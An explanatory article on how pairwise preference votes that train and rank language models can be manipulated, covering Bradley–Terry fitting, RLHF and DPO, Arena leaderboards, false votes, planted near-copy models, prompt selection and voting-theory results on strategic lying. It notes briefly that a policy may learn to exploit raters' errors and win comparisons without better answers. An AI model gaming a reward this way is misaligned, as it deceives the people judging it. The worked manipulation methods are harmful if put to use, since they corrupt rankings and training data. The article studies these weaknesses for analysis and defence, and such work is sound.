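# How pairwise preference comparisons can be manipulated in training and ranking language models

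## How pairwise comparisons train and rank language models

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these judgments. They use them to train models to produce the kind of response that wins, and to rank finished models by how often each one wins. The rater making the comparison may be a paid annotator, a visitor to a website, or another language model, called a judge model. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), developers use judge models because human judgments are very expensive to collect.

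Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that a model's rank affects which model people use, where funding goes and what developers earn. A rater with an agenda may care just as much about what a model learns. How much anyone can manipulate the result depends on how each choice is used to train or rank a model.

### The formula behind both uses

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, reads two explanations and picks the left one. The record of this holds a prompt, two texts and one choice. To turn a pile of such records into scores, most developers and leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired-comparison experiments. It gives every item one score, written ξ, and assumes that

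$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A}+e^{\xi_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B)}}$$

Two items with equal scores are equally likely to win. An item's strength, $e^{\xi}$, is often easier to think about than its score, $\xi$. An item with twice its opponent's strength wins two times out of three. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

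Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. These scores maximise the sum, over all comparisons, of the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. The model makes the strong assumption that one number per item is enough. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

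### From a comparison to a trained model

In training, the items are responses. Developers can't keep a separate score for every possible text, so they train a neural network, the reward model, that gives each response to a prompt a single score. They adjust the network until differences between its scores predict the raters' choices through the formula above. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

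Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list some advantages of having two stages: developers can test the reward model on its own, and the policy can practise on prompts for which nobody collected a comparison. The alternative is to optimise the policy on the pairs directly. Researchers hardly used this for a long time, according to the survey, until language models revived interest in it. The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It has no separate reward model. For a prompt $x$, it treats

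$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

as the score of response $y$, where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the starting model holds it back. It then puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π to make the raters' choices probable. A response gains score by becoming more likely than it was at the start.

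With either method, a false comparison can affect how the network handles other prompts. For example, a network trained on one dishonest preference for a flattering answer may also favor flattery on prompts that no rater saw.

### From a comparison to a rank

On a leaderboard, the items are whole models, and each model has one score across all prompts. The most prominent example is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how people vote there. A visitor types any prompt and sees two responses side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for either response, declaring a tie or rejecting both. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking.

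Arena chooses which models to pair. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it samples public models roughly uniformly, but shows new and leading models more often, and lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes. Arena also filters the votes it collects. According to the 2025 entries in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, its filters thin out very common prompts (which removes about 10% of all votes), remove conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name, and screen out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

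The next step is to fit scores to the votes. In an invented example, voters compare three models in pairs, casting 150 votes per pair, and the better model in each pair wins 110 of them.

| Pair | Votes for the first model | Observed win rate | Win rate after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 110 of 150 | 73% | 67% |
| B against C | 110 of 150 | 73% | 67% |
| A against C | 110 of 150 | 73% | 80% |

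A has 220 wins in total, B has 150 and C has 80. The best-fitting strengths are 4, 2 and 1, which rank A first and C last. These strengths don't exactly match the votes for any pair, because voters favored the stronger model by the same margin in all three pairs, while the formula makes A's advantage over C larger than A's over B or B's over C. The strengths do reproduce each model's total wins. When all pairs have the same number of votes, ranking by Bradley–Terry score is therefore the same as ranking by total wins, which links it to a voting rule called the Borda count.

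Some pairs of models get more votes than others. Arena corrects for this by giving less weight to votes on pairs that appear often. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this method. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

People often call the published number an Elo score, after the rating system used in chess. Arena did use Elo at first. Elo updates two players' ratings after each game, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was, so recent games weigh more and the order of games matters. This suits chess players, who improve and decline. In December 2023 Arena explained why it suited language models less well: most of them stay fixed, and the site has the full history of votes, so it can fit every score at once. The online ratings had also been rather unstable. Arena switched to Bradley–Terry and kept the look of the old numbers. The notebook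 code that bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduces has a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1000, so that

$$\text{Arena score} = 1000 + 400\,\log_{10}\!\left(e^{\xi}\right) \approx 1000 + 174\,\xi$$

If C's rating is fixed at 1000, B's rating in the example is about 1120 and A's is about 1241. A lead of 120 points means two-to-one odds of winning, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the models.

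Training and ranking have recently begun to overlap. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has since 30 July 2026 also offered rankings produced by reward models trained on millions of its users' votes. A distorted vote can now affect a ranking through a reward model as well as through the ordinary vote count.

### What a choice leaves out

Picking the better of two responses needs no shared scale, unlike marking each out of ten, where one rater's seven is another's five. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they saw no way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. By January 2024 the site had around 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, fewer than three each on average, which makes it hard to learn how harshly any one person marks. Comparisons also work for prompts that have no correct answer.

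A pairwise vote records which response a rater prefers, but not how strongly. A rater who finds the left response marginally nicer and one who finds the right response dangerously wrong each contribute one vote. The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores therefore measures how *often* raters prefer one item, which can be very different from how *much* they prefer it. A response that nine in ten raters slightly prefer to an alternative will outscore one that six in ten strongly prefer to the same alternative. Since only differences between scores count, a leaderboard also cannot show whether its top model is any good.

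The comparison also doesn't record why the voter chose the winner, which may have been more accurate or just longer. LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that ran the site at the time, tried to separate these effects by adding terms to the regression for response length and for the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each model's score then estimates its strength against an opponent with the same style. Arena used the same method in May 2026 after finding that votes from one part of the site favoured the response on the left. The method only corrects for features that somebody has thought of and can count, and it does nothing about responses that are confidently wrong.

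### Four points of attack

**False votes.** A rater can report the opposite of what they think, and this also affects models outside the pair. In the earlier example, if 20 of B's wins over C become losses, A's lead over B grows from 120 points to about 151, even though no vote involving A has changed. Paid annotators can also report false preferences in training data. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of a course text on learning from preferences, warns that annotators may label strategically if they think certain patterns will benefit them.

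**Whoever submits models can also influence the ranking.** If someone enters an exact copy of C, with the same results against A and B as the original, A's lead over B falls from 120 points to about 93, again without any new votes between A and B. This happens even though everyone votes honestly. Arena lets providers test several unreleased variants before choosing one to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) started a dispute centred on this practice. In training, whoever chooses which responses the raters compare has a similar influence.

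The choice of prompts can change a model's win rate even when every vote is sincere. Suppose a model wins 40% of its comparisons on ordinary prompts and 80% on prompts in one less common language. Its overall win rate is about 41% if that language makes up 2% of the comparisons, and 52% if it makes up 30%. A filter for dishonest raters would not detect this change. Fleisig and colleagues treat manipulating the choice of prompts as an attack in its own right, alongside false votes and planted models.

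Developers can train a model to win comparisons without giving better responses, even if they don't intend to. RLHF reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that a policy may learn to exploit errors in human judgment. Chiang and colleagues found evidence of such errors when they had graduate students re-judge 160 Arena votes, checking facts with a search engine. GPT-4-Turbo beat a weak opponent, Llama-2-13b, 81% of the time with ordinary users and 87% to 89% of the time with these experts, so the weaker model did better with people who had not checked its responses. The users and the experts agreed on 73% to 83% of individual comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to users who made mistakes or missed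 factual errors. The sample is small and the models are old, so the gap could be wider or narrower today.

### Strategy, exploitability and noise

The word "gameable," applied to a leaderboard or a trained model, can refer to several problems with different causes and fixes.

A rule for combining votes is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting a preference. The Bradley–Terry ranking is not strategyproof, because a supporter of A who prefers B to C helps A by voting for C, as the 20 altered votes showed. Collecting more honest votes would reduce the effect of each false vote but not remove the incentive to cast it.

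A policy's exploitability is how far above 50% the best possible opponent could push its win rate against that policy, assuming that raters are honest. If a policy always gives the same response and 70% of raters would prefer a particular alternative, its exploitability is at least 20 percentage points. The idea comes from the preference game, in which two players each offer a policy and the one whose response the rater prefers wins. A voting rule can be highly vulnerable to false votes even if no opponent beats the policy it ranks first.

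Rankings are uncertain even when nobody manipulates the votes. After 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents with known scores, a model's score is still uncertain by about 22 points in either direction. That margin is large when models are closely matched. In the sample ranking published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source scoring code, 63 points separate first place from tenth, so on the usual scale the leader would beat the tenth model only about 59% of the time. The company now publishes a rank spread next to each rank, showing the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow. By that rule, the second model in the sample could rank anywhere from second to sixth among the ten listed.

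More votes reduce noise, which researchers have to rule out before claiming manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues studied how one model's presence shifts the ranks of others, and as a check they also removed equal numbers of votes at random, in five trials per model. Random removal explained part of the movement, but for 38% of the models, adding or removing a single other model raised their rank more than random removal could.

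## What voting theory proves about manipulating pairwise votes

Fleisig and colleagues expected Bradley–Terry leaderboards to be manipulable before they tested any votes, because these leaderboards resemble the Borda count, which has well-known weaknesses. Economists and computer scientists have proved many theorems about false ballots, some covering every possible voting rule and others only particular rules. Nearly all assume that voters rank every candidate, which raters of language models rarely do.

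### Why some voter can gain by lying

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the central theorem. It applies to rules that collect a full ranking of the candidates from each voter and name one winner without using chance. If voters may submit any ranking and at least three candidates can win, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that the winner is always the candidate one particular voter ranks highest among those who can win. Under every other such rule, there is some election in which a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

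One way to prove this uses an older theorem about rankings. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a social ranking while meeting two conditions. The social ranking must place A above B if everyone prefers A to B, and its order of A and B may depend only on how individuals order those two. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recounts this result.

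Now suppose that a rule for choosing a winner is strategyproof. We can compare A with B by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which one wins. Then we change how the voters rank the other candidates, one voter at a time. If one voter's change flipped the winner from A to B, that voter could have a reason to lie. A voter who prefers A would submit the old ballot in place of the new one, and a voter who prefers B would submit the new ballot in place of the old one. A strategyproof rule never gives voters a reason to lie, so the comparison depends only on how they order A and B. A similar argument with three candidates at the top shows that these comparisons never form a cycle. They therefore form a social ranking that meets Arrow's conditions, so one voter dictates both the ranking and the winner.

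The theorem does not apply when there are only two candidates. Majority voting is then strategyproof, because voting for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate win. Strategyproof rules can also exist when voters' preferences are restricted. For example, if each rater has an ideal response length and likes responses less the further they are from it, a developer can choose the median of the reported ideals, and no rater can move the median closer to their own ideal by lying. Some proposals for strategyproof training algorithms use medians for this reason.

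### What chance can fix

In 1977 Gibbard extended the analysis from deterministic rules to random ones, which are closer to how a language model draws its response from a probability distribution. Voters still submit rankings, but the rule returns a probability for each candidate. It is strategyproof if ranking honestly maximises a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities lie behind the ranking. Gibbard proved that every such rule is a lottery over simple rules, each of which either lets a single voter's ballot decide the outcome or allows only two particular candidates to win. If there are at least three candidates, and a candidate whom everyone ranks first must be certain to win, the only strategyproof option is random dictatorship, which draws one voter with probabilities fixed in advance and picks that voter's favourite.

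The proof considers a voter who misreports their preferences by swapping two neighbouring candidates, X and Y, on their ballot. The swap can't change the chance that the winner comes from the candidates ranked above both, because a voter who cared only about electing one of those could then gain by lying about the order of X and Y, in one direction or the other. The same argument works at every level of the ballot, so the swap can only move probability between X and Y. Gibbard then showed that the amount moved is the sum of two parts, one that can depend on the voter's own ballot and one that can depend on how the other voters order X and Y. The first part produces the single-voter rules and the second produces the two-candidate rules.

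This allows one rule that suits pairwise comparisons well. Two candidates and one voter are drawn at random, and whichever candidate that voter prefers wins. Nobody gains by lying, since the voter only chooses between two outcomes. Each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters, which is its Borda count. Using the Borda count gives voters a reason to lie only when the candidate with the highest count is certain to win.

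### Bradley–Terry as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the link between Bradley–Terry scores and total wins to training on raters who disagree. Its term "hidden context" means anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model never sees, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these raters' choices scores one response above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count, which here is the average probability of being preferred to the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a separate unrestricted score for every response, and a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. It doesn't assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

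Halpern, Micha and colleagues give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey published in SIGecom Exchanges (2026). Fix a prompt, and let developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from the same pool. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score slightly must not improve the fit. This condition works out to

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big],$$

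where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a difference of scores and z is a response drawn from the pool. In words, the model's average predicted win rate for a response equals its actual average win rate. The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so scores and Borda counts put the responses in the same order. The identity is much older than language models. According to the survey, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had it in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

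The pool of opponents therefore needn't be uniform, but its make-up matters, because an opponent that developers draw often counts for more in every response's average. The equivalence between the fitted ranking and the win-rate ranking fails when some responses face systematically different opponents from others, because the fit adjusts for the strength of the opponents and a plain win rate doesn't. If raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the choice of opponents wouldn't affect the order, since any well-connected set of pairs would lead to the same scores, but with a mixed population of raters it does. Arena gives less weight to votes on common pairs, which brings its leaderboard closer to what a uniform pool would produce.

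Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the result on artificial data, using numbers from 0 to 1 as the alternatives. A number below 0.8 had a utility equal to its value. A number of 0.8 or more had a utility of either twice its value or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average utility. They also prove that when context is hidden, no method can reliably identify the alternative with the highest average utility from comparisons alone.

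### Three false votes in a hundred

Suppose 100 raters each judge all three pairs among responses A, B and C. Their rankings are split, with 46 raters ranking them A, B, C; 44 ranking them B, A, C; 5 ranking them C, A, B; and 5 ranking them C, B, A.

| What the raters report | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 141 | 139 | 20 |
| Three of the 44 falsely prefer C to A | 138 | 139 | 23 |
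| All 44 falsely prefer C to A, and all 46 falsely prefer C to B | 97 | 93 | 110 |

With honest votes, fitted Bradley–Terry scores put A about 6 points ahead of B on Arena's scale. Three raters who like B best then report that they prefer C to A, which puts B ahead by about 3 points, although no vote between A and B has changed. A now ranks second even though it still beats B by 51 to 49 and C by 87 to 13, which makes it a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

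The number of false reports needed depends on how often C appears. If C makes up a share *q* of the responses that developers draw for comparison, B overtakes A once the number of raters who lie in this way, out of 100, exceeds (1 − *q*)/*q*. That means three raters when all responses are equally common, ten when C makes up a tenth of the pool, and two when it makes up half. Whoever picks the responses therefore has some influence over how many raters must lie.

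Processing the votes differently changes the number of false reports needed much more. According to the SIGecom Exchanges survey, many prominent developers first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice and treat the minority as noise. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In the example, A then wins both its contests, and the three false reports have no effect. Supporters of B would need 41 false reports to make C beat A, and even that would only produce a three-way tie.

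The random rule from Gibbard's theorem removes the incentive to lie. It picks A with probability 47%, B with 46.3% and C with 6.7%. The three false reports move one percentage point of probability from A to C and leave B's unchanged, so the raters who lied are worse off. However, the rule sometimes picks C, which 90 of the 100 raters rank last. A developer could instead draw two responses at random and let the majority choose between them, which is also strategyproof. C would then never win here, but even a response that every rater ranked first would lose whenever it wasn't drawn.

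The last row of the table shows how lying can backfire. If supporters of A and B all rank each other's favourite below C, C wins. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on the manipulation of real Borda elections in two Pacific states. In Kiribati, which uses the classic Borda count for some elections, political scientists have documented strategic voting and the nomination of extra candidates to help an ally. Nauru's variant gives lower-ranked candidates much less weight, and the same tactics seem far less effective there.

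### Candidates that collude

Candidates, like voters, can cheat. At the 1982 football World Cup, many fans suspected West Germany and Austria of colluding on a result that let both advance and eliminated Algeria. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) studies such deals. In its model, every pair of entrants plays one match, and the champion is then chosen by a rule that may use chance. Two entrants may fix the match between them, and they care only about the chance that one of them becomes champion.

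A rule is Condorcet-consistent if an entrant that beats every other entrant is certain to win. Schneider and colleagues credit Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz with proving in 2009 that no deterministic rule can be both Condorcet-consistent and immune to such deals. Altman and Kleinberg extended this result to random rules in 2010. Schneider and colleagues then found that the gain from a deal can be limited to one third, but no lower.

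Three entrants are enough to show that no rule does better. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the combined winning chances of the three possible pairs add up to 2, so some pair has a combined chance of at most 2/3. That pair can fix its match so that one of them beats both opponents and must win for certain, which raises the pair's combined chance by at least 1/3. It is harder to prove that some rule keeps the gain down to 1/3, but a knockout tournament with a random draw does. For every draw in which throwing the match would help, Schneider and colleagues construct two in which it wouldn't.

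Choosing the entrant with the most wins is as vulnerable to manipulation as a rule can be. If all entrants have the same number of wins, any two can arrange for one of them to finish alone at the top, and the increase in their combined chance of winning approaches 1 as the field grows.

Larger groups can gain more. Schneider and colleagues show that no Condorcet-consistent rule can keep the gain of *k* colluding entrants below (*k* − 1)/(2*k* − 1), which is 2/5 for three entrants and approaches 1/2 as the group grows. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) gives a rule that limits the gain of three colluders to 1/2, so the best possible limit for three is between 2/5 and 1/2.

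These worst cases assume that everybody knows who would win each match. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (2021) covers three entrants in a circle, each of whom beats the next with probability 1/2 + ε. Its probabilities imply that the average gain across the three possible pairs is ε/3 + 2ε²/3 under any Condorcet-consistent rule. That is one third when results are certain, but less than two percentage points when each favourite wins 55% of the time. This offers little reassurance about leaderboards, because with thousands of votes per pair, the majority winner is almost certain even when voters split 55 to 45.

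A provider with several models on a leaderboard resembles a group of colluding entrants. Bradley–Terry leaderboards aren't Condorcet-consistent, as the 100 raters showed, so the impossibility theorems don't apply to them. But they rank by something close to total wins, and the argument about a level field applies to them too. Unlike colluding entrants, the provider can't fix a match, because visitors decide which model wins.

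A provider can get much the same effect by choosing which models to enter. Suppose A and B each win 50 of the 100 votes between them. A's provider adds A′, a copy of A with a small but visible flaw. Raters notice the flaw and prefer A to A′ in 90 votes out of 100, and the votes don't record how small the difference is. Against B, A′ still wins 48 out of 100. The totals are then 140 for A, 102 for B and 58 for A′, so A moves from a tie to a clear lead even though every vote was honest. Among hundreds of models, one copy would matter far less, and the provider would need several copies or a part of the ranking where scores are close together. Fleisig and colleagues measured the effect on recorded votes and found that it could move some models by many places.

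The tournament theorems take the list of entrants as given, so a rule that resists fixed matches can still be manipulated by adding an entrant. Mikšaník and colleagues point out that picking a winner at random, with probability proportional to wins, resists collusion by groups of any size, because fixing a match inside the group only changes which member gets the win and leaves the group's total the same. But adding A′ raises the provider's share of all wins from half to 66% (198 of 300).

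The problem also arises in training, because a language model often writes the same answer in several wordings, and each extra wording enters the comparisons as another opponent. The SIGecom Exchanges survey describes a fix by Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents, so that a group of paraphrases counts roughly as one response. Their guarantee depends on the measure of similarity someone chooses for deciding when two responses are close.

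### How hard is it to work out the best lie?

Since almost every rule can be manipulated in principle, some computer scientists hoped that manipulation might be too hard to compute. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick raised the question in 1989. They showed that under many common rules, including the Borda count, a single voter can quickly compute a useful false ballot whenever one exists. They also found a rule under which the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. In 1991, Bartholdi and Orlin proved that the problem is also NP-hard under the single transferable vote. In 2011, two groups of researchers showed that it becomes NP-hard under the Borda count when two voters coordinate.

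NP-hardness concerns only the hardest cases, however, and an attacker rarely meets those. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein found a simple procedure for coordinated lying under the Borda count that never needs more than one voter beyond the true minimum. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan showed in 2008 that even random lies can work. Their result covers three-candidate elections with random votes, under any rule that treats the candidates alike and isn't close to a dictatorship. In such elections, some voter who submits a random false ranking will gain with a probability that shrinks only polynomially as the number of voters grows. Later work extended this result to elections with more candidates.

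Groups can find the Borda count hard to manipulate because each ballot has to be a complete ranking, so pushing one rival down pushes another up. Pairwise voting removes these hard cases because raters can vote on each pair separately. Suppose a group controls the remaining votes on some pairs and wants B to finish with the most wins. It gives B every vote that involves B, then has to spread the other wins so that no rival passes B's total. Deciding whether this is possible is the same problem as deciding whether a baseball team can still finish first in its league, which Schwartz solved in 1966 with a fast network-flow method.

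Fleisig and colleagues compared an exhaustive method, which recalculates the leaderboard for each possible vote, with a rule of thumb that needs no recalculation. Both worked well. Finding the best model to copy, or the best language to prompt in, took less than five minutes on one processor for all 55 models in their data.

### From elections to language models

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies even though raters see scattered pairs and never submit a ranking, because Gibbard proved his 1973 version for any kind of ballot. If a procedure can produce at least three outcomes and isn't a dictatorship, it can't give every participant a way of voting that is best whatever the others do. Honesty is safe in a two-candidate election, but here the votes on each pair feed into a contest among many candidates. The supporter of A from the earlier example, who prefers B to C and sees only that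 pair, benefits from a false vote for C if B threatens to overtake A. If A has no chance and C is B's main rival, an honest vote is better.

A rater who sees only a few pairs has less power to manipulate the results. Arena chooses which models a visitor compares, so a visitor may never see a pair where lying would help. Raters still have an incentive to lie, but they have fewer chances to do so, and a manipulator has to cast more votes to compensate.

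A bigger gap is that voting theorists assume a ballot reports what the voter wants to happen, while Arena asks which response is better. An employee of a provider may think the rival's response is better and still want the employer's model to win. In voting theory, this employee's vote for the employer's model is honest. A strategyproof rule would give the employee no reason to misstate that aim, but it would still count the biased vote, because strategyproofness doesn't protect against voters whose aims have nothing to do with the quality of the responses.

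The theorems also have to hold when the outcome is something other than a single winner. A leaderboard ranks every model, and a supporter may be satisfied with raising a model from ninth to fifth, which is easier than changing who comes first. In training, the outcome is a policy. Conitzer and colleagues note that one can treat probability distributions over responses as the alternatives, even if raters only judge single responses. This is the setting of Gibbard's 1977 theorem.

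Standard RLHF doesn't produce any of the random rules that he found to be strategyproof. In the idealised case, the trained policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where β again sets how strongly the starting model holds the policy back. Apply this to the 100 raters, with a starting model that writes all three responses equally often and β = 0.1. Honest votes lead to a policy that gives response A 58% of the time and B nearly all the rest. After the three false reports, A's share drops to 46% and B gains what A has lost. With β = 0.02 the same three reports take A from 84% to 30%. The random rule left B's share unchanged, and the exponential doesn't. Halpern and colleagues warn in the SIGecom Exchanges survey that optimisation can magnify small errors in the scores in just this way. Other random rules aren't safe either. A maximal lottery,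 the random choice that no other lottery beats on average, always picks a unanimous favourite without being a random dictatorship, so raters can manipulate it too.

Manipulation also depends on what the voter knows about the other votes. The theorems show that a profitable lie exists for some combination of other people's votes, and the three raters in the example had to know that A led by only two wins. This is easy to find out on a public leaderboard, where the scores are visible, and Fleisig and colleagues worked from a published set of more than 100,000 Arena votes. Their early trials also suggested that exact knowledge is unnecessary, because on pairs without the favoured model, voting for the weaker model was typically the best choice. The voter must still recognise the anonymous models. A paid annotator usually sees neither the other annotators' choices nor the fitted scores. An annotator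 acting alone still has an incentive to lie but has to guess how, and a mistaken guess can help the wrong response, as happened when both camps promoted C.

The reward model strains the theorems most. The Borda equivalence relies on a separate score for every response, whereas a neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters. The effect of one vote is easiest to see in a simple reward model that gives each response a list of numerical features φ and scores it as a weighted sum of them. After one training step of size η on a vote for *y* over *y*′, the score gap between any other two responses *u* and *v* changes by

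$$\eta\,(1-p)\,\big(\varphi(u)-\varphi(v)\big)\cdot\big(\varphi(y)-\varphi(y')\big),$$

where *p* is the probability that the model had given to that vote. A false preference for a flattering answer therefore raises flattering answers on other prompts to the extent that their features differ in the same direction. It has no effect where the features are unrelated. The size of the spread depends on the network, and no voting theorem supplies it.

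Shared parameters can even break guarantees that the Borda count normally provides. The survey reports a theorem by Ge and colleagues for reward models of this simple kind, fitted with Bradley–Terry or similar methods. They constructed cases in which every rater prefers one response to another but the fitted model ranks the two the other way round. This can happen because fitting prioritizes the kinds of comparison that affect the total error most, and a unanimous preference may affect it little. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. Because such cases exist, nobody can assume that a deployed reward model ranks responses exactly by Borda count, though the theorem doesn't show how often trained networks behave like this.

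### Which results survive

| Result | On a leaderboard | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Carries over, through the version for any kind of ballot | Carries over if the outcome is a single fixed response |
| Gibbard's theorem on random rules | Not needed, since the ranking is deterministic | Carries over if raters care about the probability of each response |
| Borda equivalence | Close to exact when all pairs have equal weight | Weakens, because responses share parameters |
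| The one-third bound on collusion | Doesn't apply, since the ranking isn't Condorcet-consistent | Doesn't apply |
| Weakness of total wins to collusion | Weakens, since providers choose entrants but not votes | Reappears as sensitivity to near-copies |
| Computational hardness | Offers no real protection | Not established for reward models |

The voting-theory results that hold up best are the least informative about how much a lie can gain. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that a profitable lie exists somewhere, but not how far or how soon it would move a model in the ranking. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that such universal guarantees can be too pessimistic about realistic data and too optimistic about participants who adapt. They describe an alternative from research on learned auctions, where designers search for the most profitable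 lie and record how much it gains. A weak search can miss the best lie and make the auction look safer than it is. Experiments on leaderboards and reward models have the same limitation, because each measures only the best attack the researchers tried.

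## Theory of raters who misreport their preferences in training

Researchers who study training give each rater a reward function to measure how much the rater gains by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the previous section's simple reward model, with separate weights for each rater. Rater *i* values response *y* at θᵢ · φ(*y*), where φ(*y*) lists features such as length or politeness and θᵢ holds the rater's weight on each. Each of *k* raters compares *n* pairs of responses, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values as the scores. The developer turns all the comparisons into one policy and wants it to have high social welfare, meaning a high average value across raters.

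A rater lies by picking false weights and answering as someone with those weights would. The gain from lying is

$$\text{gain}_i = J_i\big(\pi(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i})\big) - J_i\big(\pi(D_i, D_{-i})\big).$$

Here $D_i$ contains the rater's honest comparisons, $\tilde{D}_i$ the false ones and $D_{-i}$ everyone else's. Training on the reported comparisons produces a policy π, and $J_i$ is that policy's average value under the rater's true weights. Whatever the other raters report, the rater's expected gain from misreporting is never positive under a strategyproof procedure and never exceeds ε under an ε-strategyproof one.

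In this model, how consistently a rater picks one response over another across many votes shows how strongly they prefer it. Someone who values one response one unit more than another picks it 73% of the time, and someone who values it ten units more picks it almost every time. Raters can therefore exaggerate a preference by always picking the same response.

### How one rater can spoil a policy

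Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing training methods reward lying. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, chooses the policy with the highest average value, using the lowest plausible average when the data are uncertain. Suppose that rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about humour. Response *a* has half a unit of each, and response *b* has three quarters of a unit of detail and no humour. With honest raters and plenty of data, the method picks *a*, which has an average value of 1/2 against 3/8 for *b*. Rater 1 then pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail. This lowers rater 1's reported value for *a* to zero, so the method picks *b*. Rater 1's true value rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and rater 2's falls from 1/2 to zero.

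MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, maximises the value that the worst-off rater receives. The same lie works here if rater 2 gives detail and humour a weight of 1/2 each. With honest reports, the method chooses *a*, which gives both raters 1/2. After the lie, rater 1 appears to get nothing from *a*, so the method switches to *b*. If the policy can mix the two responses, it gives *b* four times out of seven, and rater 1 still gains from lying.

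A lie can do far more damage when it concerns a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten raters each give accuracy a weight of 1, although the method allows weights of up to 10. An eleventh rater cares only about some other feature. Response *a* has almost one unit of accuracy and nothing else. Response *b* has no accuracy, 0.01 units of the feature the eleventh rater likes, and slightly more units of semicolons than *a* has of accuracy. The eleventh rater claims to give semicolons a weight of 10. The reported totals are then 9.9990 for *a* and 9.9995 for *b*, so *b* wins, and the true total falls from almost 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater who lies this way can destroy nearly all the welfare that the limits on weights and features allow.

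The trick works because the honest raters use only a tenth of the strength they could have claimed. A developer could block it by rescaling every rater's weights to the same overall length, since the eleventh rater would then count for 1 against the other ten raters' 10. But rescaling doesn't remove the incentive to lie. In the example with detail and humour, *b* still beats *a* after rescaling, by 0.53 to 0.50.

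### When everyone exaggerates

If one rater can gain by exaggerating, the others can too. *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when they all do. Several providers of training data each choose a position within fixed limits, and the model's position is a weighted average of theirs. Each provider wants the model to be as close as possible to its own target.

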